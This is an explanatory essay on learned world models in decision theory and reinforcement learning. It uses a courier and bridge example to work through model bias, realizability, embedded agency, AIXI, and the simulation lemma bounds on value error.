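# How errors in a learned world model affect an agent's choices

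## What a world model is and how an agent chooses with one

A world model is whatever an agent uses to predict the consequences of its possible actions. For a chess program it is the rules of chess, for a weather service it is equations describing the atmosphere, and for a person driving to work it is a rough sense of which roads jam and when. Unlike the chess program, an agent that has to learn its model has limited experience to learn from, so the model will differ from the world somewhere. Sometimes the difference ruins a decision, but often it has no effect, and its size alone does not determine which happens. Decision theorists, statisticians, economists and machine learning researchers have worked on this problem, and they use mostly the same terms.

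That vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting step by step. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent acting in an *environment*, the actual process that produces consequences. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state. The *transition probability* P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent also receives a *reward* at each step, a single number that measures how good the step was for it. Real agents often see only part of the state, so *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) separates the state from the *observation* that reaches the agent, and lets the agent base its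 actions on its whole history of observations and actions.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. The *value* of a policy π is the expected total reward from following it:

V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over all possible chance outcomes. The *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. (Zhu uses the other common convention, which adds up undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps.) A reward of 1 at every step for ever has a value of 1/(1−γ), so 1/(1−γ) is used as the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps ahead that count. It is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

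Let M be the environment and M̂ the agent's model of it. Each has its own transition probabilities, so every policy π has two values, V_M(π) in the environment and V_M̂(π) in the model. The agent can compute only the latter, so it picks the policy π̂ with the highest value in the model and gets V_M(π̂) in the environment. If π* is the policy that does best in the environment, the model's errors reduce the value the agent gets by V_M(π*) − V_M(π̂). In the terminology of *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), the agent compares *rollouts*, the sequences of steps it imagines with its model, but its reward comes from *trajectories*, the sequences of steps in the real environment.

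### The bridge and the ring road

A courier has to deliver a parcel across a river. Taking the ring road always gives a reward of 7. The bridge is shorter and gives a reward of 10 if it is open, but 0 if it is closed, because the courier then arrives too late. The courier chooses a route in a single step, so the discount has no effect. The courier knows the rewards, so the model only has to supply p, the chance that the bridge is open.

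Crossing has an expected reward of 10p, so it is the right choice when p exceeds 0.70. Suppose the courier's model puts p at 0.75 while the true chance is 0.65. In the model, crossing is worth 7.5, more than the ring road's 7, so the courier crosses. Its true value is 6.5, so the courier loses 0.5 per trip on average. If the true chance is instead 0.90, the error in p grows from 0.10 to 0.15 and the error in the bridge's value grows from 1 to 1.5, but the courier loses nothing because crossing is the right choice.

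The usual measure of the difference between two probability distributions is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For a finite list of outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If one distribution gives "open" a probability of 0.75 and the other gives it 0.65, "open" and "closed" each differ by 0.10, so the distance is 0.10. With 0.75 and 0.90, it is 0.15. The measure works well for prediction, but it gives the smaller distance to the mistake that does the courier more harm.

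Where might a figure like 0.75 come from? The textbook answer is *Bayes' rule*, which tells an agent how to shift its confidence among hypotheses when data arrive:

P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

Suppose the courier considers two hypotheses, that the bridge is open with probability 0.65 and that it is open with probability 0.90, and initially gives each a probability of one half. The predicted chance of an open bridge is then the average, 0.775. One morning the bridge is closed. A closure had probability 0.35 under the first hypothesis and 0.10 under the second, so Bayes' rule lowers the weight on the second from 0.50 to about 0.22, and the predicted chance of an open bridge drops to 0.706. The courier should still cross, but only by a small margin. A second closure in a row lowers the prediction to 0.669, and the ring road becomes the better choice.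 Bayes' rule only shifts weight among the hypotheses the agent started with and never adds a new one, so its best-known guarantees depend on *realizability*, the assumption that the true environment is among those hypotheses.

### Where the errors come from

A wrong number in the model can have several origins, and they call for different remedies.

*Estimation error* comes from having too little data. Suppose the true chance that the bridge is open is 0.65, but the courier has found it open on fifteen of twenty trips and so estimates 0.75. Over twenty trips, the observed frequency typically differs from the true chance by about 0.11, so an error of 0.10 is ordinary. More data reduces this kind of error, typically to about 0.01 over two thousand trips.

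*Model bias* is error that remains even with unlimited data, because none of the models the agent can represent is correct. Suppose the bridge closes mostly in high wind. It is open on 90% of calm days and 30% of windy days, and three quarters of the days in a year are calm. The courier's model stores a single probability that the bridge is open. With endless data that probability settles at 0.75, the correct average, so the courier crosses every day, even though on windy days the bridge is worth 3 and the ring road 7. More trips will never fix this error, but a model with separate probabilities for calm and windy days would fix it quickly.

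Poor *coverage* means that the training data leave out situations or actions that the agent now needs predictions about. A courier who has worked only in summer has good figures for summer, but in January the model still returns 0.75, even though none of its data involve ice. A thousand more summer trips would improve the summer estimate but not the January one. This need not be a case of bias either, because the courier's set of models might well include the right one for winter.

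Chance can also lead to a bad outcome, even when the model is accurate. A courier who knows that a bridge is open nine days in ten will still find it closed one day in ten, and choosing the bridge was still the right decision on those days. Because a single bad outcome looks the same whether the model was wrong or the courier was unlucky, an agent needs a run of outcomes to tell the two apart.

### Explicit models and models hidden in behaviour

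So far the courier's model has been explicit, a number that someone could write down. Many artificial agents have explicit models too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of agent in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward. A *model-based* agent learns a model of the transitions and rewards and plans with it. A *model-free* agent learns directly from interaction which action is best in each state, and has no separate component that predicts anything. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal copy of it.

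If Brooks is right, errors in a world model are a problem only for some designs. But it is not always clear which designs have a world model. Zhu notes that people apply the term to predictors of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, and that one can view even a plain policy as implicitly containing a model. For example, a policy that reliably takes the bridge on calm days and the ring road on windy ones encodes something about wind and bridges, even if no one can find a wind variable inside it.

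*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this suspicion precise with a theorem. The conference proceedings list the paper as *General agents need world models*, by Richens, Everitt and Abel. It defines a world model more narrowly than Zhu does, as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities with a bounded error. According to the theorem, anyone who can query a sufficiently capable agent's policy can recover such an approximation from the agent's choices alone.

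The assumptions are that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities do not change over time, and that the agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. The agent observes the full state and does not randomize. It is given goals, such as "reach this state next" or "reach that state eventually", which can be combined into sequences or either-or combinations. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*, n. The agent is also competent, meaning that on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1−δ) times the best achievable chance. Here δ is the *failure rate*, and an agent with δ = 0 is optimal. The assumptions do not require the agent to satisfy any axioms of rationality or to work in any particular way inside.

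The extraction works by offering the agent a choice between two goals and watching which one it pursues. For example, an examiner asks the courier to try the bridge twenty times and to commit beforehand to either "open at most r times" or "open more than r times". The examiner repeats the question for every r from 0 to 20. A capable courier commits to "more than r" when r is small and to "at most r" when r is large. If the true chance that the bridge is open is 0.65, the courier switches at r = 13, the median number of open days in twenty, and dividing 13 by 20 gives 0.65. This estimate is a little coarse, because any true chance between about 0.62 and 0.67 would produce the same switch, but more trials make it more precise. A good but imperfect courier, with δ above zero, may choose wrongly near the switch, where the two commitments are almost equally likely to succeed, which makes the estimate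 less precise but still usable.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the recovered probability P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

where P is the true transition probability. It helps to put numbers in. For P = 0.65 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound is about 0.07 at depth 101 and about 0.02 at depth 1,001. If the failure rate rises to 0.5, the bound at depth 1,001 is still only 0.03. So depth does most of the work. An agent that often fails at very long tasks, but fails no more than some fixed fraction as often as the bound allows, must still carry accurate information about its environment. For the bridge, a guarantee tight enough to separate 0.65 from the threshold of 0.70 needs goals with slightly more than 200 sub-goals, which is a lot to demand of a courier.

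At the other extreme, the guarantee does not hold for agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the very next state even though an observer can infer nothing about the probabilities from its policy. The courier's single trip partly illustrates why. Even with a ring road to compare against, an observer who sees the courier choose to cross can infer only that the courier's figure is above 0.70.

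Richens and colleagues also tried the procedure in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, training agents on random experience of increasing length. None of these agents met the theorem's conditions, since each failed completely at some goals. The recovered probabilities were still close to the true ones on average, and the average error shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem gives for the worst case. This is encouraging for the method, though an environment such as a city would have far more states.

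### What the theorem leaves open

Older theorems reached similar but weaker conclusions. The "good regulator" theorem of 1970 supposedly showed that anything which controls a system must be a model of it, but Richens and colleagues point out that even a policy that takes the same action in every state can count as a "model" in that theorem. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem fits beliefs and preferences to any agent whose choices are consistent enough, but those beliefs can be wildly false. The 2025 theorem recovers the true probabilities by assuming that the agent succeeds in the environment.

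Richens and colleagues note a variant that is more relevant to an agent with a faulty model. It assumes that the agent's choices are near-optimal according to its own model, instead of assuming that they succeed in the environment. The same procedure then recovers the agent's own model, including its errors. The courier who believes 0.75 when the true figure is 0.65 would switch at 15 open days instead of 13, and the examiner would infer the mistaken belief from that switch.

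A sceptic could fairly say that the proof depends largely on its choice of goals. Those goals are bets on frequencies, so it is not very surprising that an agent that bets well contains the frequencies in some form. Work from 2026 has weakened the other assumptions and made this dependence on the goals clearer.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that randomize. For these agents the error bound is looser, and the failure rate must stay below one half, since otherwise the agent could toss a coin between the two commitments and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that far fewer goals are needed, since either-or choices between just two sequences are enough. The result also extends to partial observability, even when all states look identical to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals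 refer to the hidden states, so the agent may achieve one without knowing it, and that the best strategy in the proof is to choose a commitment and then act at random, which means the agent uses its knowledge only in the opening choice. If the goals concern observations instead, an agent that cannot tell any state from any other can be optimal without knowing anything about the world behind its observations.

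Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, takes the other approach, using bets on future observations and requiring the agent to do well only on average. An agent that rarely bets wrongly must distinguish in memory between any two histories that call for opposite confident bets. If the fog looks the same on two mornings, but the radio announced repairs before one of them, a competent courier has to remember the announcement. These bets alone don't reveal the exact probabilities, because an agent facing a chance of 0.65 and one facing a chance of 0.90 will both bet on "open" every time. Recovering the probability requires offering the same bet against a range of known lotteries. The ring road is one such lottery, since its sure payment of 7 has the same expected value as a 0.70 chance of 10. Varying that payment would reveal the probability on which the courier acts. With ten evenly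 spaced payments and faultless choices, Nayebi's bound gives a typical error of at most 0.05.

Some knowledge of the environment remains unavailable even then. Nayebi describes two environments in which every action leads to either outcome with probability one half. In one, a hidden coin alone determines the outcome, while in the other, the action flips the coin's result. The environments differ in what *would* have happened had the agent acted otherwise, but their transition probabilities are identical, so no amount of competence at the tested goals can distinguish them.

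Richens and colleagues state explicitly that their theorem proves that a capable agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model for planning or anything else. The information could be stored in a vast table of habits. This may hardly matter to the courier's employer, since a habit that fits a chance of 0.75 loses the same 0.5 per trip as a calculation that uses 0.75.

The theorem also doesn't show that a capable agent's model is accurate everywhere, because the model can miss rare events. If a bridge collapses once in a thousand crossings, then at depth 1,001 and a failure rate of 0.1, the bound on the model's error is about 0.0015. That is larger than the 0.001 probability of collapse, so an agent could satisfy every condition of the theorem with a model in which the bridge never collapses.

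Realistic agents may not meet the theorem's conditions. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that an agent which acts on the current state alone, without randomizing, and falls short of optimal cannot keep to one failure rate over all goals at every depth. It will always fail at some sufficiently long goal, so ever longer goals cannot be used to certify that its model is ever better. Lu and colleagues propose testing one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. If an agent passes, the guarantee is much tighter. For P = 0.65, depth 20 and a failure rate of 0.05, their bound is about 0.04, against 0.16 from the original theorem. However, their procedure takes the true probability as an input and checks the agent against it, so it suits an examiner who already knows that probability.

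They describe a capable agent as one whose world model is accurate only in parts. On a shopping website, success may depend on logging in and submitting the order form, so an agent that predicts those steps well can succeed even if it is badly wrong about the rest of the site. The courier might likewise be accurate about the bridge to within a percentage point and hold absurd beliefs about the ferry in the next town, which does no harm until a parcel has to go there.

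## Why the agent's hypotheses usually leave out the true world

The best-known guarantees of Bayes' rule depend on realizability, a condition on the agent's *prior*, which is the set of weights it gives its hypotheses before seeing any data. The prior must put some positive weight, however small, on the process that generates the observations. Game theorists make the same assumption about players' beliefs about one another, and say that such beliefs contain a *grain of truth*.

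For a statistician estimating one fixed proportion the assumption costs little, because the hypotheses can cover every number between 0 and 1. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that it is far more demanding for an agent that lives in the world it is trying to predict. They contrast two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees on a screen and affects only through a controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be. Emmy lives inside the world that she acts on, so she has to reason about a thing that contains her. One can set out the case against realizability for an agent like Emmy as follows:

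1. The agent is part of the world.
2. It therefore has less capacity than the world and cannot store all the world's detail.
3. Exact prediction requires that detail.
4. So the truth is not among the hypotheses the agent can use.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent doesn't have the capacity to hold a complete model of the world, because that model would have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself.

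### Can a part contain the whole?

Taken literally, that claim is false, because a program can contain a full description of a larger program that includes it. It can use the same trick as a *quine*, a program that prints its own complete source code without reading it from a file. A quine stores one piece of text and uses it twice, as instructions to follow and as material to print. Demski and Garrabrant themselves use this trick in a thought experiment where an agent and its universe are two short programs, each with access to the other's code.

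A large world can also have a short description. The Game of Life, devised by John Conway in 1970, is an infinite grid of black and white cells, where each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The full rule takes only a few sentences to state. Life can simulate any computer, so a machine built inside the grid could store the rule and a simple starting pattern, which together exactly describe an infinite world.

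Counting memory states shows only that an agent with limited memory can't consider every possibility the way Alexei does. An agent with 20 bits of memory has about a million possible memory states. Forty road segments, each either open or blocked, have about a trillion possible arrangements, so the agent can have a separate memory state for fewer than one arrangement in a million. The true arrangement might still happen to be among those it stores, but an agent that has to learn about its world doesn't know beforehand which ones to keep.

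### Knowing the laws but not their consequences

An agent may have the right description of the world and still be unable to use it. Suppose the bridge authority publishes its exact closing rule, a simulation of wind and traffic that takes a full day to run on the courier's computer. The courier now knows the rule but at eight in the morning still has to guess whether the bridge will be closed. Demski and Garrabrant call this *logical uncertainty*, uncertainty about what follows from one's own beliefs. They note that an agent could know the true physics and starting conditions of its universe and still work out the consequences only very roughly.

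Logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what a hypothesis implies, undermines Bayes' rule because updating requires P(data | hypothesis). If a courier can't compute whether a published schedule rule predicts that a bridge will be closed this morning, finding it closed gives the courier no reason to raise or lower the probability of that schedule rule. Standard Bayesian theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent already knows every consequence of its beliefs.

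An agent that also assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, and updates them as proofs come in, still starts without a correct hypothesis about mathematics. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with everything that follows from a sufficiently rich theory. Demski and Garrabrant report that such an agent's beliefs can swing wildly as proofs accumulate. In 2016, Garrabrant and co-workers proposed *logical induction*, a weaker standard that requires the agent's beliefs to withstand only betting strategies that can be computed quickly.

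To simulate its world exactly, an agent inside that world must also simulate itself running the simulation, and that computation may never finish. The agent can write out the simulation's full text using the technique behind quines, which are programs that print their own source code, but this doesn't ensure that the simulation finishes running.

However, agents seldom need exact predictions. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* shows that an agent with *a* possible acts and *c* possible consequences needs to distinguish at most c^a states of the world to make a decision. The courier has two acts and three possible rewards, so there are at most nine states. Because the ring road always gives a reward of 7, two are enough: bridge open and bridge closed. A coarse hypothesis can even be true. If nothing the courier can observe helps to predict closures, "open with probability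 0.65, independently each day" may be an exact description at that level of detail.

A simplified model stops being true when the detail it omits affects what the agent sees, as the wind does. The courier can add wind to the model, but closures may also depend on repairs, accidents and football matches, and the courier can remember only a limited number of causes. The argument therefore leaves no general reason to expect the truth to be among the hypotheses that a limited agent can both store and compute, though it does not prove that the truth must be excluded.

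### A map that changes the road

Demski and Garrabrant also give an example that does not depend on size. Someone has to map the final route of a road that is still under construction, and the builders will build the road to contradict whichever map they see. Every map the mapmaker could draw is therefore false, however much the mapmaker can remember.

The courier would be in the same position if a hostile bridge keeper read the courier's forecast each morning of the probability that the bridge would be open. The keeper closes the bridge if the forecast is above 0.5 and opens it if the forecast is below 0.5, so a forecast of 0.9 guarantees that the bridge will be closed. Only a forecast of 0.5 can be right, and only if the keeper responds to it by tossing a coin.

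When agents try to outguess each other, their hypotheses very often leave out the true world. Game theory resolves the endless outguessing in rock-paper-scissors with a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Each plays every move with probability one third. But this solution assumes the players' beliefs about each other without explaining how they could learn them. To learn the equilibrium from experience, each player needs a prior with some weight on the other's actual strategy, which is itself the product of reasoning about the first player. The best response to a class of strategies often lies outside that class, so two Bayesian players can each use a strategy that the other's hypotheses leave out. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a broad prior that avoids this.

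*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein, 2016) solves the problem in theory with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. When any definite answer would make itself false, the oracle answers at random. Suppose the hostile keeper asks whether the probability that the bridge will open is above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Always answering "yes" would be wrong, and so would always answering "no". If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the probability is exactly one half, and neither answer counts as wrong.

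Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows that if a Bayesian agent's hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle, its best policy is also such a program. Equally powerful agents can therefore include one another among their hypotheses. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this solution to players who do not know the rules of the game, and Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend it to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Realizability is thus a coherent assumption even for agents that are part of the world they model. But these agents need unlimited computation. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a program can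 approximate a reflective oracle more closely the longer it runs, but they still consider the lack of any computational bound a serious limitation.

### What Bayesian prediction keeps

Without realizability, Bayesian prediction keeps one strong guarantee, and the proof takes two lines. Let w_h be the prior weight of hypothesis h, and let h(x) be the probability that h gives to the whole sequence of observations x. The agent predicts with the weighted average of its hypotheses, so its own probability for the sequence is

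m(x) = Σ w_h h(x) ≥ w_h h(x)

because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. *Log loss* charges a forecaster −log of the probability it gave to what actually happened, added up over all observations. Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

log loss of the agent ≤ log loss of h + log(1/w_h)

for every hypothesis h on the list and every possible sequence of data. Nothing in the derivation refers to the source of the data.

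A bridge is open on 90% of calm days and 30% of windy days, but a courier has only two hypotheses, which give it a probability of 0.65 or 0.90 of being open on any day. The courier weights them equally. In 200 typical days, 150 calm and 50 windy, the bridge is open 150 times. Using base-2 logarithms, the loss is 169 bits for the 0.65 hypothesis, 189 for the 0.90 hypothesis, and 170 for the courier's weighted average. The average therefore loses 1 bit more than the better hypothesis, which is the most the bound permits, since log₂(1/0.5) = 1. With a million equally weighted hypotheses, the limit on this extra loss would still be only about 20 bits over the agent's lifetime.

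A forecaster who knew the true probabilities for calm and windy days would have a loss of only 114 bits. After 2,000 days, the courier's loss is still at most 1 bit more than that of the hypothesis 0.65, but about 546 bits more than that of a forecaster who knew the true probabilities. The guarantee only limits the agent's loss relative to its own hypotheses, so its usefulness depends on how good the best of them is.

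### What it loses

Demski and Garrabrant list several things that can go wrong without realizability, including that the agent's confidence may never settle. Suppose the courier hears on the radio every morning whether the bridge is open. An open bridge multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.90 hypothesis over the 0.65 one by about 1.4, and a closed bridge divides them by 3.5. If the true chance is about 0.794, the two effects cancel on average, and the logarithm of the odds drifts at random forever. In some months the courier is almost certain of 0.65 and takes the ring road, and in others almost certain of 0.90 and crosses, even though crossing is right the whole time. The drift lasts forever only if the balance is exact. If the true chance were 0.80, the courier would eventually settle on 0.90, but it would take roughly 4,000 mornings for the steady trend to outweigh the noise.

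Settling on one hypothesis doesn't guarantee accuracy either. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, the events it calls 65% likely happen 65% of the time. On the wind-dependent bridge, the courier comes to favour the hypothesis with the lower loss, which gives the bridge a 65% chance of being open. The bridge is open on 75% of days, so this forecast is not calibrated. The courier values crossing at 6.5 when it is worth 7.5 on average, and therefore takes the ring road.

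A hypothesis with nearly optimal log loss can still misestimate an expected value by any amount, because log loss doesn't depend on the stakes. Suppose the bridge collapses once in a thousand crossings, and each collapse lowers the agent's utility by 10,000. That risk reduces the expected value of crossing by 10, which is more than crossing would otherwise be worth. A hypothesis that puts the chance of collapse at one in a million is only about 0.01 bits per crossing worse than the truth, yet it misses almost all of that reduction.

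The agent may also misidentify causes. If high wind both closes the bridge and cancels the ferry, but none of the courier's hypotheses include wind, the best of them may be that ferry cancellations close the bridge. That hypothesis predicts well until the courier persuades the ferry company to sail in high wind, when it wrongly predicts that the bridge will be open.

### Why AIXI still needs the truth on its list

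An agent might avoid these problems by considering so many hypotheses that it leaves out almost nothing. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an extreme example whose hypotheses include every computable environment. Each hypothesis is a program, and a program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler environments get more weight. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under the weighted mixture.

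The log-loss bound also applies here. However long AIXI runs, its predictions are at most 1,000 bits worse than those of any predictor that can be written as a 1,000-bit program. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that AIXI does not have to assume that the world is computable, because its predictions will compete with those of every computable predictor even if it isn't.

But the bound covers only the observations that the agent makes. A courier who takes the ring road every day predicts its reward of 7 perfectly and has zero loss, whatever the courier believes about the bridge. To show that AIXI also *acts* well, theorists have had to assume realizability. If the environment is a random draw from AIXI's prior, AIXI gets the highest possible expected reward, but that is true almost by definition. The more informative result concerns a variant that uses *Thompson sampling*, drawing a hypothesis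 at random according to its current weights and acting on it for a time. In any environment on its list, this variant's performance approaches the best possible. The true hypothesis keeps some weight, so the agent keeps acting on it now and then and sees the results. If the truth is not on the list, the agent can never draw it, and the proof fails. Demski and Garrabrant wrote in 2019 that nobody knew whether AIXI performs well without realizability.

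AIXI is not computable, so its hypotheses do not include a world that contains AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter examine a modified version, *joint AIXI*, which predicts its actions and observations as a single sequence, as though the same laws produced both. Its hypotheses still leave out the process that chooses the actions. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can prevent joint AIXI from learning even an environment that repeats each action back to it. For some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the observations so far falls to zero. The flaw is partly technical, since the predicted probabilities in this framework can add up to less than one. When they are rescaled to add up to one, the agent learns every deterministic environment in its class. The negative result also assumes the worst possible sequence of actions, which joint AIXI might never choose, so it remains open whether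 the agent would learn to behave well in practice.

### Savage's small and grand worlds

Leonard Savage recognized the problem in 1954, in *The Foundations of Statistics*, the book that gave Bayesian decision theory its standard axioms. He defined a state of the world as a description that leaves out nothing relevant, and distinguished the *small world* of a particular decision from the *grand world* that contains everything. In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), his son recalls that Savage explained his approach with two proverbs. "Look before you leap" stands for listing every possibility and planning for each one in advance, and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" stands for dealing with possibilities as they arise. *Making decisions in large worlds* uses the proverbs to define a small world as one in which it is always feasible to look before leaping. According to Binmore's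 *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), Savage considered it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world, although many modern Bayesians do so.

Savage still had to explain when a small world is good enough. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) describes his answer as an ideal in which the agent has implicitly considered everything it leaves out, so adding detail never changes the choice. The paper rejects this ideal and treats changes of mind as a normal part of deliberation. Either view can be right for the courier. If the courier must choose a route before seeing the weather, the average of 0.75 already accounts for wind, so adding wind to the model doesn't change the choice. If the courier can look out of the window first, adding wind lets the courier cross only on calm days, which raises the average reward from 7.5 to 8.5.

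*Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) quantifies the distinction between small and big worlds for a decision maker with limited memory. If memory grows faster than the number of possible states of the world, learning approaches the ideal Bayesian result. If memory grows no faster than the number of states, and the prior does not concentrate on a few of them, performance eventually gets worse as the world grows, even though the decision maker has more memory than before.

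### The big world hypothesis

Reinforcement learning researchers call a similar idea the *big world hypothesis*. Khurram Javed presented it in a talk in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* and developed it with Richard Sutton in 2024. It holds that in many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which therefore cannot represent the best policy. This is an empirical claim about typical problems. If it is right, an agent should keep adjusting an approximate model to suit its current circumstances instead of expecting to arrive at a final one. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes testing whether an artificial environment reproduces this situation by checking that a large increase in an agent's capacity always improves its performance substantially.

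Earlier work modelled the agent's limits by capping its memory or computing power. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) instead derive these limits from the agent being part of the world. Their environment, such as the Game of Life, can simulate any algorithm and follows the same local rule everywhere. An agent is a finite region of this environment, with inputs and outputs at its boundary. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the region's size limits the agent's capacity. A larger agent has a higher limit, but there are always patterns of behaviour that it cannot produce.

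They also want to show that such an agent should never stop learning, and for that they give it a particular goal, *interactivity*:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

K is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour, and the second term allows that program to use the past. Endless repetition scores low because a short program can produce it even without the past, and random noise scores low because knowing the past doesn't shorten its program. Since nobody can compute K in general, Lewandowski and colleagues approximate interactivity by the prediction errors of a frozen predictor minus those of one that keeps learning. In their experiment, an agent observed only its own actions and tried to maximize this difference. Deep linear networks sustained their scores and scored much higher with more layers, while the scores of the standard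 nonlinear networks they tested collapsed.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent with this goal does worse if it stops learning. But this result depends largely on how the goal is defined, because a predictor that stops learning scores zero by definition. The proof does not show that an agent pursuing ordinary rewards must keep learning forever. For example, a courier whose bridge is open with a constant probability of 0.65 could safely stop learning once its estimate of that probability was good enough. Lewandowski and colleagues also call the link between interactivity and the ability to adapt speculative. Their limit on capacity applies whatever the agent's goal, but it restricts what an agent can do, not what it can describe. A large enough agent in the Game of Life could store the exact rule of its infinite world and still be unable to work out what will happen next.

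## How small prediction errors become errors in expected value

An agent's model may be nearly right at every step even if the agent's hypotheses don't include the true world. The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the difference between a policy's expected value in such a model and its expected value in the environment.

### Deriving the lemma

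Misplacing a share δ of the probability changes an expected value by at most δ times the gap between the values of the best and worst outcomes. The courier's two possible rewards for taking the bridge differed by 10, so putting the chance of an open bridge at 0.75 instead of 0.65 caused an error of 0.10 × 10 = 1 in the bridge's expected value. Suppose the agent knows the rewards, which all lie between 0 and 1, and its predictions of the next state are never off by more than δ in total variation distance. Its error in the expected reward at the next state is then at most δ.

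On a longer task, the outcomes of a step are whole futures. With rewards between 0 and 1, a future is worth between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so the gap can be as large as the effective horizon. Let V(s) and V̂(s) be the policy's value from state s in the environment and in the model. Both include the same immediate reward, so they differ only in what comes afterwards:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ [ Σ P(s′)V(s′) − Σ P̂(s′)V̂(s′) ]

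The sums run over the possible next states s′, and P and P̂ are the probabilities of reaching them from s under the policy. Adding and subtracting Σ P̂(s′)V(s′) splits the difference into two parts:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The sum containing P − P̂ comes from the misprediction at this step, and it is at most δ/(1−γ). The other sum is an average, over the next states, of the same kind of difference that the derivation started with. If D is the largest such difference from any state, this average is at most D. Therefore

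D ≤ γδ/(1−γ) + γD

and solving for D gives the lemma:

D ≤ γδ/(1−γ)²

The bound contains two factors of the horizon, 1/(1−γ), because one misprediction can make the predicted path wrong for the rest of the horizon, and the agent can make a new misprediction at every step. If mistakes have no lasting consequences, one factor disappears. For example, if the courier crosses every day and the state of the bridge one day doesn't affect its state the next, each misprediction affects only one reward, and the total error is at most γδ/(1−γ). Errors in the rewards also contribute only one factor, because a wrong reward doesn't change the predicted path. If the agent misjudges each reward by up to ε, this adds at most ε/(1−γ) to the total error.

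Suppose δ = 0.01, which is about the error left in the courier's estimate of the bridge after two thousand trips. At γ = 0.9, the largest possible value is 10 and the bound is 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the largest possible value is 100 and the bound is 99, which rules out almost nothing. If mistakes had no lasting consequences, the same δ and γ would give an error of at most 0.99 out of 100.

The version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) has an extra factor of 2, but it uses the average error over the states that the policy visits in the model instead of the worst error anywhere. That average is often much smaller because it leaves out errors in states the policy never visits.

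### A tighter bound

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the standard derivation counts some errors more than once. In effect, it allows for a further δ of the probability to be misplaced at every step, or tδ after t steps. With δ = 0.01, the total reaches 100% after 100 steps and 200% after 200, which is impossible.

They instead track the *overlap*, the share of the probability on which the model and the environment still agree. At least 1−δ of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1−δ)ᵗ is left after t steps. This is 37% after 100 steps and 13% after 200. Only the remaining probability can lead to a wrong reward, and the reward can be wrong by at most 1 per step. Adding this up over all steps gives

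D ≤ Σ γᵗ [1 − (1−δ)ᵗ] = 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ))

For δ = 0.01, the bound Σₜ γᵗ[1 − (1−δ)ᵗ] is about 0.83 at γ = 0.9 and 49.7 at γ = 0.99. Replacing the bracket with tδ gives the older bound, γδ/(1−γ)², which is 0.9 and 99 for the same values of γ. The two bounds nearly agree when δ is small compared with 1−γ, as it is at γ = 0.9.

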